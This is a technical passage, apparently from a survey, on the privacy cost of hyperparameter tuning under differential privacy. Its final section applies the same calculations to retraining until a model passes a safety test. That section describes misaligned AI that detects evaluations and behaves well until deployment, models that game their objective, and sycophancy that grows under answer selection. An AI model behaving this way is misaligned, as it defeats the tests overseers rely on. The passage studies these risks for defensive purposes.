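Lowering the bound on privacy loss from 230ε to 3ε takes about four times as much training. Lowering it from 3ε to 2ε by the same method is infeasible, which is why known thresholds are valuable. If the developer knows a score that only the good setting reaches, retraining until a model reaches that score also keeps the privacy loss within 2ε, and it takes 100 runs on average.

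### Why useful procedures cost about 2ε

Liu and Talwar prove that no general selection procedure can have a privacy parameter much below 2ε and still be useful. Suppose that one of K candidates would almost always win if every candidate ran once. A useful procedure need only pick this candidate with probability at least K^(−α), for a small positive α. For large K, any such procedure has a privacy parameter of at least (2 − 6α)ε.

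The argument compares datasets that differ in many records. In a neutral dataset, every candidate scores 1 with probability about 1/√K and otherwise scores 0. For each candidate j, there is another dataset in which j almost always scores 1 and every other candidate scores 1 with probability only about 1/K. Moving from the neutral dataset to this one raises j's chance of scoring 1 by a factor of about √K and lowers the others' chances by about the same factor. Changing one record can shift all these chances at once by a factor of e^ε, so about ln K/(2ε) changed records are enough to get from the neutral dataset to the other.

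With K candidates, the selection procedure must pick some candidate j with probability at most 1/K on the neutral dataset. On the dataset where j dominates, it must pick j with a fairly high probability. The probability of picking j therefore has to change by a factor of nearly K, which is a log ratio of about ln K. Spread over ln K/(2ε) records, this is about 2ε per record. The candidates move in opposite directions, and the procedure has to respond to the gap between them.

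This result is consistent with the (2 + η)ε bound. That bound falls below 2ε when η is negative, but procedures with negative η are not useful in the required sense. Their chance of ever trying the one good setting among m stays below m^η, however large the average number of runs. For η = −0.5 and 100 settings, that chance is below 10%. The developer usually trains only once or a few times, and a large average comes from rare, very long searches.

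For the lower bound, such a procedure has α = −η. The lower bound is then (2 − 6α)ε and the upper bound is (2 − α)ε, so they never cross. A developer can get a privacy cost below 2ε only by accepting a low chance of finding the best setting, and that chance falls as the number of settings grows.

The 3ε bound for random stopping is also close to the true cost in the worst case. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* constructs a base algorithm with three possible outputs, where C scores highest, then B, then A. The algorithm looks only at whether the number of records is even or odd, so adding or removing any one person switches it between two distributions. With ε = 1 the probabilities are:

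| Output | Even number of records | Odd number of records |
|---|---|---|
| C (best) | 10% | 27.2% |
| B | 0.272% | 0.1% |
| A (worst) | 89.7% | 72.7% |

The number of runs is geometric with a mean of 1,000. With these values, the closed formula for random stopping gives a 0.026% probability that the developer releases B from the even dataset and a 0.0013% probability from the odd one. The log ratio of these probabilities is 2.96, and the bound is 3. The chance of B itself contributes 1.00 to the log ratio, the chance of an output better than B contributes 0.99, and the chance of one at least as good as B contributes 0.97.

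The example works because B is more likely on the dataset where its stronger competitor, C, is less likely. B must also be rare, because otherwise it would dominate the chance of "B or better" and make that chance higher on the same dataset, when the example requires it to be lower. The developer releases B from the even dataset only about once in 3,800 times, so a δ of three in ten thousand would cover the event. The example settles the question for pure differential privacy and arbitrary base algorithms. A better bound may still be possible for a specific base algorithm, such as DP-SGD.

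### The price of reliability

Repetition can also make an unreliable algorithm reliable. Suppose a run reaches a good score half the time. Without a privacy requirement, each additional run halves the chance of never reaching that score, so 20 runs reduce that chance to about one in a million.

Random stopping loses this advantage. The developer stops after the first run with probability γ, and that run is bad half the time, so the chance of failure is at least γ/2. Summing over every possible number of runs gives an exact chance of γ/(1 + γ). To reduce this to one in a million, γ must be about one in a million, which means about a million runs on average.

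In 2025, Talwar, in *Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection*, asked whether a cleverer procedure could have both a constant privacy cost and a modest number of runs. The answer is no. Let β be the chance of failure, let cε be the privacy cost when each run costs ε, and let T be the average number of runs on whichever dataset needs the most. Then, for sufficiently small δ,

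T ≥ ¼ · (8β)^(−1/(4c)).

For a fixed c, the number of runs has to grow as a power of 1/β, whereas without privacy it grows only as the logarithm of 1/β.

The proof uses two datasets that differ in about ln(4T)/ε records. Almost every run on the favourable dataset produces a good model, while a run on the unfavourable one does so with probability at most 1/(4T). The datasets differ in just enough records for a private training algorithm to behave this differently on them.

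1. On the unfavourable dataset, the procedure makes at most 2T runs with probability at least one half, because its average is at most T.
2. In that case it has at most an even chance of ever seeing a good model. It can release only models that it has seen, so overall it releases a bad one at least a quarter of the time.
3. Privacy limits how much this probability can fall for each record that changes. On the favourable dataset the procedure must therefore still release a bad model with a probability of at least roughly (4T)^(−4c)/8.
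4. Releasing a bad model on the favourable dataset is a failure, so β is at least this large. Rearranging gives the bound on T.

Talwar extends the argument to procedures that also train on altered copies of the dataset, and to hyperparameter tuning, where the number of runs is multiplied by the number of settings. These versions have weaker constants in the exponent.

Even in the basic version, the inequality is informative only about growth. For a failure chance of one in a million and a privacy cost of 3ε, it gives T ≥ 0.66, which is true of any procedure that trains at least one model. The proof rules out logarithmic growth at constant privacy cost, but it does not establish that a developer with this target needs close to a million runs.

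Intermediate choices exist. Talwar combines the two approaches by carrying out the whole random-stopping procedure c times and releasing the best of the c winners. Each repetition then needs a failure chance of only β^(1/c), and the total privacy cost is 3cε. For a failure chance of one in a million, the figures are:

| Procedure | Average number of runs | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random stopping, once | 1,000,000 | 3ε |
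| Random stopping, twice | About 2,000 | 6ε |
| Random stopping, three times | About 300 | 9ε |
| Fixed number of runs | 20 | 20ε |

Doubling the privacy cost from 3ε to 6ε cuts the amount of training by a factor of 500, so the middle rows are much more practical than the first. Fixing the number of runs still requires the least computation. With many runs and a small ε, its privacy cost is also lower than the value in the table if the developer accepts a small δ and uses the square-root form of composition.

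The lower bound holds even if everyone knows what score counts as good. It is consistent with retraining until a pass, which has a 2ε privacy guarantee and takes two runs on average when half of them pass, because T must also cover unfavourable datasets. On a dataset where passing is very rare, the same procedure would take an enormous number of runs. If the developer gives up with probability γ after each failed run, the chance of failure on the favourable dataset is about γ, and the average number of runs on an unfavourable one can approach 1/γ. A developer with a known threshold may well finish after two runs, but the guarantee depends on their being willing to make a million if the runs keep failing.

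### Finding a threshold privately

Of these procedures, retraining until a model reaches a threshold score weakens the privacy guarantee least, but the threshold must not depend on the private data. The developer may be able to set it from public data or an earlier project. Otherwise, the developer has to use the private data to learn what score is achievable, and that step needs its own privacy guarantee.

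Liu and Talwar treat this as a testing problem, where the task is to go through a list of private training procedures, each with a threshold, and find the first whose chance of reaching its threshold exceeds a target. This extends the sparse vector technique, a standard method for answering a series of "is it above the threshold?" questions in which only the first "yes" uses up privacy budget. That technique needs scores that barely change when one record changes. The median score of a private training procedure can jump from one extreme to the other when a record changes, so adding noise to the score would not hide a person's record.

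Their solution is to add the noise instead to the log odds of passing, which is the logarithm of the chance of passing minus the logarithm of the chance of failing. If a run is ε-differentially private, each of these logarithms changes by at most ε, so the log odds change by at most 2ε. The test adds Laplace noise to the log odds of each candidate and of the target, and reports the first candidate whose noisy log odds are above the target's. The total privacy loss is a chosen value ε₃, however many candidates the test rejects.

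The noise makes the test imprecise. Suppose it accepts the ninth candidate, and we want to be 90% confident about that candidate's real odds of passing. If ε₃ equals ε, we can prove only that the odds are at least 10^(−24) times the target. To guarantee at least half the target odds, ε₃ would have to be about 80 times ε. The error is usually smaller than these worst-case bounds allow, but a developer can rely only on the bounds.

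The exact odds are unknown in practice, so the full method estimates them from many runs. Liu and Talwar use a version of it to find a threshold, then retrain until a model passes. The combined privacy loss is 2ε + ε₀ with a small δ, and the released model scores nearly as well as the median run of the best candidate. This avoids the extra ε that random stopping adds when the threshold is unknown.

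The saving is theoretical. The bound on the number of runs contains the factor

((R + 1)/β²)^(6 + 12ε/ε₀),

where 1/R is the allowed shortfall in the score and β is approximately the allowed chance of failure. For R = 10, β = 0.1 and ε₀ = ε, this is 1,100 to the 18th power, or about 10^54. Even with an unlimited ε₀ it would exceed 10^18. Liu and Talwar leave the improvement of these constants as an open question.

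## Privacy bounds for tuning models trained with noisy gradients

The 2ε and 3ε bounds for random stopping require the base algorithm to satisfy pure differential privacy, which DP-SGD does not. Suppose a sum of gradients is 0 on dataset D and 1 on the neighbouring dataset D′, and training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a noisy result y, the log ratio of the probability densities on D and D′ is (1 − 2y)/(2σ²). This grows without limit as y becomes more negative, so no finite ε covers every output, and the 2ε and 3ε bounds give no guarantee.

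A version with δ does apply. Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024) show in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* that if each run is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the number of runs is geometric with mean m, then releasing the best run is (3ε + mδ, mδ)-differentially private. But this triples ε, even though the privacy loss for most outputs of DP-SGD is far below ε. Researchers have obtained much smaller bounds by describing the privacy loss of a single run in more detail.

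### Rényi differential privacy

Pure differential privacy limits the largest possible privacy loss L (the log ratio of an output's probabilities on D and D′), whereas Rényi differential privacy limits an average in which large losses count more. A procedure has a Rényi loss of at most ε(λ) at order λ > 1 if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and an output drawn from D,

ln(E[e^((λ−1)L)]) / (λ − 1) ≤ ε(λ).

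Near order 1, this is close to the plain average of L, and it approaches the largest loss as λ grows. When a developer runs several private steps on the same data, the steps' Rényi losses add up at each order, which makes the definition convenient for DP-SGD.

For Gaussian noise, the Rényi loss is proportional to the order. A procedure is ρ-zCDP (zero-concentrated differentially private) if its Rényi loss is at most ρλ at every order λ above 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a quantity that one record can change by at most Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A 0.1-zCDP run therefore corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.24Δ. Papernot and Steinke note that zCDP does not describe DP-SGD with random batches well, but they consider it close enough for illustration.

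A Rényi bound at any order λ also gives an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee with

ε = ε(λ) + (ln(1/δ) − ln λ)/(λ − 1) + ln(1 − 1/λ).

The developer picks δ and then uses the order that gives the smallest ε.

### Papernot and Steinke's theorem

Papernot and Steinke analyse the same random-stopping procedure as for pure privacy, with the number of runs K again following the truncated negative binomial distribution with parameters η and γ. At order λ, the Rényi loss of the release is at most

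ε(λ) + (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂) ε(λ̂) + (1 + η) ln(1/γ)/λ̂ + ln(E[K])/(λ − 1),

where λ̂ is a second order that the developer can choose freely. If the base algorithm has a pure ε, both orders can go to infinity. The last two terms then vanish, which leaves the (2 + η)ε of the pure bound.

For example, with a 0.1-zCDP base algorithm, δ = 10⁻⁶, and the number of runs drawn from the logarithmic distribution (η = 0) with a mean of ten, the best orders are λ = 12.7 and λ̂ = 6.0. A mean of ten requires γ = 0.027.

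| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε(λ) | The privacy loss of the winning run itself | 1.27 |
| (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂) ε(λ̂) | The difference between D and D′ in how strong the competing runs are | 0.50 |
| (1 + η) ln(1/γ)/λ̂ | Rare events that an averaged bound on the competing runs leaves open | 0.60 |
| ln(E[K])/(λ − 1) | The extra chances that repetition gives to an unlikely model | 0.20 |
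| Conversion to (ε, δ) | The part of the distribution beyond δ | 0.88 |

The total is ε = 3.45, compared with 2.14 for a single run. If the developer instead trains exactly ten times and adds up the losses, the total is 1-zCDP, or ε = 7.77.

### The Poisson distribution

The number of runs can also follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which stays much closer to its mean. It includes a small chance of no runs at all, in which case the developer releases a fixed output that ignores the data. If one run has a Rényi loss of ε(λ) and is also (ε̂, δ̂)-differentially private, Papernot and Steinke prove that the release has a Rényi loss of at most

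ε(λ) + μδ̂ + ln(μ)/(λ − 1), provided that e^ε̂ ≤ 1 + 1/(λ − 1).

The condition forces ε̂ to be small, at most 0.095 when λ = 11. An ε̂ this small requires a large δ̂, about 0.14 for Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.1. The theorem then multiplies δ̂ by the average number of runs.

The next table compares the distributions for the same base algorithm. The last column gives the released model's average quantile among the scores of single runs.

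| Number of runs | ε at a δ of one in a million | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 2.14 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic, mean ten | 3.45 | 0.75 |
| Poisson, mean ten | 3.78 | 0.90 |
| Geometric, mean ten | 4.07 | 0.83 |
| Exactly ten | 7.77 | 0.91 |

The Poisson figure uses the exact δ̂ for Gaussian noise, while a developer who knows only that the run is 0.1-zCDP gets 4.6. With the exact value, the Poisson distribution is better than the geometric one in both columns and finds a model nearly as good as the one from ten fixed runs. Its advantage disappears in long searches because μδ̂ grows in proportion to the number of runs. For an average of 100 runs, ε is about 14 with the Poisson distribution and 4.05 with the logarithmic one.

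### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and Steinke tested the distributions by tuning the learning rate of a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They drew learning rates between 0.025 and 1 on a logarithmic scale and fixed everything else: 60 passes through the data, batches of 256, a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.1 (the noise's standard deviation divided by the clipping limit). They repeated the whole search 500 times and compared the average accuracy of the best model at each level of total privacy loss.

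The Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given privacy loss. That fits the table above, because the search was easy, with a single hyperparameter, and a few runs were enough to find a good value. For harder searches, the researchers calculated that the negative binomial distribution with η = 0.5 is better, but only if the developer can accept a total ε of about 4 or more. Results with η = −0.5 were very poor. The researchers consider the differences between the distributions fairly small overall, so the choice is unlikely to be critical.

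### Whether the overhead is constant

In a 2022 conference paper, Papernot and Steinke describe privacy bounds that either do not depend on the number of repetitions or grow logarithmically with it. They warn that accounting for tuning may double or triple the privacy parameter.

The constant factor of 2 + η applies only to pure differential privacy. For a 0.1-zCDP base algorithm, a single run has an ε of 2.14. With the logarithmic distribution, ε rises to 3.45 for an average of ten runs, 4.53 for 1,000 and 5.67 for a million, which is 1.6 to 2.6 times the single-run value. "Double or triple" is therefore a fair description of the effect on ε for any realistic search. Adding up the losses of 1,000 runs would give an ε of 172.

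The average number of runs is a poor measure of how thorough a search is. The logarithmic distribution often produces only one or two runs, so even when it averages 1,000 runs, the released model has an average quantile of 0.89. A Poisson distribution that averages ten runs gives 0.90 at a lower ε. A developer who chooses the logarithmic distribution for its small overhead may therefore do a hundred times as much training and end up with a slightly worse model.

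As with pure privacy, the modest overhead depends on the runs being independent and their number staying secret. One Rényi bound must also hold for every setting in the search. If the search includes the noise level or the number of training steps, the developer has to use the bound for the least private setting, even if a more private one is selected. When the overhead is prohibitive, Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting two guarantees, one for the base algorithm alone and one that includes tuning.

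### Privacy profiles

Some of the 3.45 comes from the method of calculation. Converting a Rényi bound to (ε, δ) loses accuracy, and Papernot and Steinke's theorem requires a conversion at the end. For a single run with Gaussian noise and ρ = 0.1, the exact ε is 1.99, while the conversion gives 2.14.

Koskela and colleagues avoid the conversion by working with the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Let δ(ε) be the profile of a single run and m the average number of runs. For the truncated negative binomial distribution, the profile of the release is at most

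m · δ(ε − (1 + η) ln(e^ε₁ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · δ(ε₁)))

for any ε₁ ≥ 0. The multiplier m means that a single run has to meet a δ ten times smaller than the target if the average is ten runs. The logarithm covers the comparison with the other runs, and the developer chooses ε₁ to minimize it. In the worked case, the smaller δ raises the exact ε of a single run from 1.99 to 2.21, and the comparison adds 0.94, for a total of 3.15.

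The bound needs only the (ε, δ) values of a single run, which software can compute for DP-SGD. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) uses it to include the privacy loss from tuning when comparing DP-SGD with another private training method.

Koskela and colleagues also derive a closed formula for Gaussian noise. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses it with a geometric number of runs. The formula is convenient in proofs but poorly suited to reporting the privacy of a release. In the worked case, for the geometric distribution with mean ten, it gives ε = 7.92, while evaluating the privacy profile numerically gives 3.57. The formula's bound is also slightly worse than the one obtained by adding up the Rényi losses of ten runs.

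They also analyse a binomial number of runs, which can stay even closer to its mean than a Poisson number. They find that making the amount of training more predictable in this way weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly.

### An analysis specific to DP-SGD

*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* uses the entire trade-off curve of a single run. For an observer deciding whether a model came from D or D′, the curve T(a) gives the lowest false-negative rate achievable at each false-positive rate a. A single (ε, δ) pair bounds this curve from below with straight lines, which overstates the observer's ability. The exact curve is available for Gaussian noise.

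If E[K] is the average number of runs and ω(u) = E[K · u^(K−1)], the release has

ε_total = ε + max over a of ln(ω(1 − a)/ω(T(a))),

where ε is the value for a single run at δ/E[K]. In the worked case, a single run again accounts for 2.21, but the comparison with the other runs now adds only 0.61, for a total of 2.82. The next table applies each description of the base algorithm to the same procedure, with an average of ten runs and a δ of one in a million.

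| Description of a single run | Logarithmic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| One (ε, δ) pair | 4.41 | 6.62 |
| Rényi losses | 3.45 | 4.07 |
| Privacy profile | 3.15 | 3.57 |
| Trade-off curve | 2.82 | 3.01 |

The published comparison shows similar reductions in ε. For a base algorithm with ε = 1, a δ of one in 100,000 and an average of 21 runs, the trade-off curve gives an ε of 1.55, while Rényi accounting gives 1.86. When the number of runs follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1,000, the figures are 2.54 and 3.09. Even the smaller figures are well above the leakage that privacy attacks have demonstrated.

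The theorem works for any distribution of the number of runs, but it doesn't always give the tightest bound. For a Poisson distribution with mean ten, it gives 3.98 in the worked case, compared with 3.78 from Papernot and Steinke's theorem.

Applying the theorem to DP-SGD involves a further approximation. With random batches, the trade-off curve only approaches the Gaussian one as the number of steps grows, with an error proportional to one over the square root of that number. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* argues that this is acceptable because large models often train for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting ε is still an estimate for any particular run, and a proved bound would require a curve that is valid for the actual number of steps.

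All four calculations in the table apply to the same training procedure. A developer who used random stopping and kept the settings can therefore recalculate the ε of an old release without retraining.

### Tuning on a random subset of the data

A developer can also tune on a small random sample of the private data and then train once on all of it. Koskela and Kulkarni proposed this in 2023, building on Papernot and Steinke's procedure. Sampling reduces the privacy loss because most people's records are not in the sample, and an observer doesn't know whose are.

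Suppose each record enters the sample with probability q, independently of the others. If the tuning is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the sample, it is (ε_sub, qδ)-differentially private for the full dataset, where

ε_sub = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

With q = 10%, the 3.45 from the worked case falls to 1.40. The final training run on all the data adds 2.14, so the total by simple addition is 3.54, slightly more than the original 3.45 for tuning on the full dataset. With q = 5%, the total is 3.07. Accounting for both stages in Rényi terms could lower these totals.

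The saving in computation is more reliable. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, ten runs on a tenth of the data take as long as one full run. With the final run, the whole procedure takes about as long as two full runs instead of ten.

The best settings for the sample may not suit the full dataset. At the same sampling rate, a tenth of the data gives batches a tenth as large, so the same noise is ten times as large relative to the average gradient. Koskela and Kulkarni therefore extrapolate the settings from the sample to the full dataset instead of copying them. An inaccurate extrapolation can make the final model worse, but it doesn't affect the privacy guarantee.

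### Searches that learn from earlier runs

Papernot and Steinke's theorem does not cover adaptive search, in which developers try new settings close to the best ones so far. Composition does, and it also allows the number of runs to be fixed and public.

Mohapatra and colleagues studied adaptive tuning with this kind of accounting. According to Koskela and colleagues, they showed that adding up Rényi losses often gives a lower ε than Liu and Talwar's random stopping when the number of candidates is reasonable. This is true in the worked case, where seven runs together have an ε of 6.32, while a geometric number of runs with mean seven has an ε of 6.53 if we describe each run by a single (ε, δ) pair.

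The better bounds for random stopping have reversed this comparison. Drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution with mean ten now gives an ε of 2.82, while even two runs in sequence give 2.92 by exact calculation. An adaptive search would have to find good settings almost immediately to be worthwhile. A developer could make each run more private, but fitting ten runs into the privacy budget of one requires about 3.2 times as much noise in each.

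*DP-HyPO* keeps the number of runs random and secret. It lets earlier results influence the choice of the next setting but limits how far the search can move from its original random distribution.

### Accounting for the released run only

A developer who needs a certain accuracy may want to find the smallest privacy loss, ε, that achieves it. One approach is to start with a small ε and double it until a model is accurate enough. If ε starts at 0.1 and the smallest sufficient value is just above 0.4, the developer trains at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. These losses add up to 1.5, almost four times the value needed.

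Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, reduce this factor to about two. They use ex-post differential privacy, in which the privacy parameter depends on what the developer releases. For every output o and every pair of neighbouring datasets,

Pr[M(D) = o] ≤ e^(ε(o)) · Pr[M(D′) = o].

Suppose the candidates have ε values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the developer releases a model from the candidate with ε = 1. The privacy parameter for that release is about 2, even if the search also ran the candidate with ε = 4 and compared its model with the winner. With ordinary random stopping, every candidate would count as having ε = 4, and the privacy parameter would be at least about 8. Ghazi and colleagues describe their result as counterintuitive.

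They explain the idea with a version of the sparse vector technique, which stops at the first query whose noisy value reaches a noisy threshold. Each query can change by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets. The noise on the threshold has privacy parameter ε′, and the noise on query i has parameter εᵢ. To compare D with D′, the proof does the following:

1. It raises the noise on the threshold by 1, which changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε′.
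2. It leaves the noise on the rejected queries alone. Their values rise by at most 1 and so does the threshold, so the procedure still rejects them.
3. It adjusts the noise on the accepted query by at most 2, which changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(2εᵢ).

The total is 2εᵢ + ε′, and the parameters of the rejected queries do not appear. The proof for tuning follows the same pattern.

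The developer learns the final ε only at the end, so the strongest guarantee they can give in advance is about twice the largest ε in the search. A developer with a fixed overall budget can subtract each release's ε from that budget and stop when nothing is left. Ghazi and colleagues also prove a Rényi version that covers DP-SGD. In their linear regression experiments, this version did better than earlier ex-post methods, which work only for simple Laplace or Gaussian noise.

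Chaturvedi and colleagues identify a weakness in using similar techniques to test whether a candidate's chance of passing reaches a target. With T candidates and an allowed failure chance of β, the test reliably rejects only candidates whose chance of passing is below roughly β/T times the target. For ten candidates and β = 10%, this threshold is 1% of the target, and a larger privacy budget doesn't help. Their own test can use a larger budget to narrow the gap between the threshold and the target, and its privacy guarantee is pure even if the candidates have only (ε, δ) guarantees.

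### Carrying settings over from smaller models

If a developer chooses the settings without using the private data, only the final run adds to the privacy loss. A small model takes much less compute to tune than a large one, but its best learning rate is usually wrong for the large one. Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, is a set of scaling rules that corrects for this in ordinary training by adjusting each layer's learning rate to the layer's width (its number of units).

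In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show why these rules fail for private training. Clipping keeps the useful part of the gradient at about the same size at any width, but the effect of the noise grows with the square root of the width. If the learning rate shrinks to limit this effect, wide layers hardly learn anything.

Their solution is to give the small model the same ratio of noise to signal in every layer as the large one. In one example, the small model's layers have 128 units and the large model's have 8,192. The large model trains with a noise multiplier of about 1, so the small one needs a multiplier of 6.91.

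In tests on a five-layer network that classifies small photographs, the best learning rate for DP-SGD fell by a factor of 5.7 with standard scaling as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but rose by a factor of only 1.6 with the new rules. At the largest width, accuracy was 41.8% with the new rules and 41.2% with standard scaling tuned directly at that width. For a version of the language model GPT-2 with 788 million parameters, tuning on a model with 76 million cut the time for each run from about 30 minutes to 11.

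The ε = 2 reported for the large model in these experiments excludes the search on the small model. Wang and colleagues state that the search must either use public data or have its own privacy guarantee, which the developer adds to that of the final run. They say the search adds little privacy loss, but they give only formulas for the amount, not a figure.

How much the search runs add to the total ε depends on how much narrower the small model is than the large one. With plain Gaussian noise, ρ falls with the square of the noise, so a run with 6.91 times the noise has about 1/48 of the ρ. If the final run is 0.1-zCDP, ten such search runs on the private data raise the total ε only from 2.14 to 2.38. But in the GPT-2 experiment, the small model was a quarter as wide as the large one, so it needed at most twice the noise. Ten search runs would then raise the total ε to at least 4.27, which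 is more than the ε for tuning the large model directly with random stopping.

### The methods compared

Every entry in the table is for a 0.1-zCDP base algorithm, ten runs or an average of ten, and a δ of about one in a million. For random stopping, the number of runs follows the logarithmic distribution.

| Method | Total ε | Computation | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, adding Rényi losses | 7.77 | Ten full runs | None on how the search adapts |
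| Random stopping, Rényi losses | 3.45 | Ten full runs on average | Secret number of runs, no adaptation |
| Random stopping, privacy profile | 3.15 | Ten full runs on average | As above |
| Random stopping, trade-off curve | 2.82 | Ten full runs on average | As above, and approximate for DP-SGD |
| Random stopping on a 10% sample, then one full run | 3.54 | About two full runs | Settings must carry over to the full dataset |
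| Ex-post accounting | About twice the ε of the released run | Depends on how many runs the search draws | Final ε unknown until the release |
| Private search on a model 1/64 as wide, then one full run | 2.38 | Ten small runs and one full run | Models may differ only in width |
| Search on public data, then one full run | 2.14 | Search runs and one full run | Needs public data similar to the private data |

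## Calculations for retraining or retesting until a model passes a safety test

The other per-run guarantee limits the failure probability p, for example to 1%. Here, a model is faulty if it violates the stated property and sound otherwise. The guarantee's implications for the released model depend on how the developer chose that model.

### Releasing the best of k runs

If the runs are independent, the chance that all k models are sound is (1 − p)^k. The developer can release a faulty model only if at least one run produced one, so

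Pr[released model is faulty] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one model is faulty is 18%. If faulty models always score higher than sound ones, this is also the chance that the released model is faulty. When the runs are not independent, the chance is at most kp, or 20% here, because the probability that at least one run fails cannot exceed the sum of the runs' failure probabilities. To keep the worst case for 20 independent runs at 1%, the failure probability of a single run would have to be about 0.05%.

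The actual figure depends on how faults relate to the score. Let η(u) be the chance that a model at quantile u of the score distribution is faulty. The best of k runs has a quantile with density k·u^(k−1), so the chance that the released model is faulty is the integral of η(u)·k·u^(k−1) from 0 to 1. With p = 1% and 20 runs, the results are:

| How faults relate to the score | Chance that the best of 20 is faulty |
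|---|---|
| η falls in a straight line from 2% to 0 | 0.1% |
| No relation | 1% |
| η rises in a straight line from 0 to 2% | 1.9% |
| Only the top 1% of scores are faulty | 18% |

Therefore, if faults are only mildly related to scores, even a very long search at most doubles the failure probability. Large increases occur when faults are concentrated among the very best scores.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing among a language model's answers and measures the slope of η. Consistency training fine-tunes a model on its own answers, and some versions generate k candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The researchers sorted the candidates into ten groups by score and measured the share of misaligned answers in each. The share usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. In a 70-billion-parameter model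 with an induced tendency to game its objective, it ranged from 47% to 56%.

With slopes this flat, choosing the highest-scoring answer should make little difference. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was an exception. Fine-tuning on unselected answers lowered it by 0.7 points, while two methods that scored and selected answers raised it by 4.2 and 7.8 points. The researchers attribute the increase to the selection and advise against treating a larger k as a safety guarantee. They measured answers from models with deliberately induced faults, so a developer cannot assume that η is equally flat across training runs.

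### Retraining until a run passes

Now suppose the developer retrains until a model passes a safety test. Faulty models pass with chance a and sound ones with chance b, so a single run passes with probability s = ap + b(1 − p). The developer releases a faulty model after run j with probability (1 − s)^(j−1)·ap, and releases some model after run j with probability (1 − s)^(j−1)·s. Dividing the first by the second gives

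Pr[faulty given a pass] = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

This has the same form as the r/s in the proof of the 2ε privacy bound. In terms of odds, the test multiplies the odds that a model is faulty by a/b. With p = 1%, three tests give very different results:

| Faulty models that pass (a) | Sound models that pass (b) | Average number of runs | Chance that the released model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
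| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.3 | 8.3% |

In the first row, the test removes most of the faulty models. In the second, it discards half of all models, whether or not they are faulty. In the third, it favours faulty models. A test that penalizes admitted mistakes could do this, because an honest model would often fail it and a model that hides its mistakes would pass.

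The factor (1 − s)^(j−1) cancels in the division, so the number of attempts doesn't affect the result. If the runs are independent and p, a and b stay the same, a model that passes on the 50th attempt is as likely to be faulty as one that passes on the first, because the 49 discarded models had no influence on it.

A developer rarely knows a, but ap is at most p, so the chance that a passing model is faulty is at most p/s. The developer can estimate the pass rate s from their own records. If half of the runs pass, the chance is at most 2p, and if one in ten passes, it is at most 10p. The average number of runs is 1/s, so the bound is p times that average, which resembles the kp bound for the best of k. The earlier example in which one in five of the returned models is unsafe reaches this bound exactly.

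A developer can also combine the two practices by collecting several passing models and releasing the one that scores best. With the first test in the table, each passing model is faulty with probability 0.11%, so the best of 20 is faulty with probability at most 2.2%, compared with at most 18% without the test.

### How often faulty models pass

The results of these calculations depend on a. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a "naïve safety case" in which a can be calculated from the length of the test. It assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves on each input with a known probability, such as 1%, independently of the other inputs. Such an AI passes N test inputs with probability 0.99^N, while an aligned AI always passes. Starting from even odds, 1,000 clean results reduce the odds that the AI is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

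The calculation treats the AI's behaviour as fixed. If a misaligned AI can tell that it is being tested and behaves well until deployment, a is close to 1 however many inputs the test contains. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish that a model is aligned if the model can recognize an evaluation, because misaligned models can produce the same results as aligned ones. In that case a = b, so retraining until a model passes leaves the failure probability at p.

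### Changing the recipe after a failure

Developers often find out why a model failed and change the training recipe before they train again. Attempt j then has its own values pⱼ, aⱼ and bⱼ, and the formula must use the values for the attempt that passed. A guarantee proved for the original recipe may not hold for the changed one.

The change may remove the cause of the fault, which lowers p, or it may leave the fault in place and remove only the signs that the test looks for, which raises a. Suppose p stays at 1% and b at 90%, and each change doubles the chance that a faulty model passes, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. The chance that a passing model is faulty then rises from 0.11% to 0.22%, 0.45% and 0.89%. After three changes, a passing model is almost as likely to be faulty as an untested one, at 1%. The number of attempts now matters because the developer has used each test result to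 shape the next model.

An experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how results on a familiar test can differ from results on an unfamiliar one. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check whether a user is authorized to do something. Partway through, the researchers let permission also depend on information the programs had not needed to check before. They rescored all stored programs and let the rewriting continue with feedback from the updated tests. After 60 edits, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on those tests, but 3 were unsafe on independently composed tests that had played no part in the editing or selection. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not, so some of this gap may reflect harder questions.

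Relying on outdated passes did much more damage. When the researchers kept the old scores, 22 of the 48 selected programs were unsafe on the updated tests, although the archive contained a correct program in all 22 cases.

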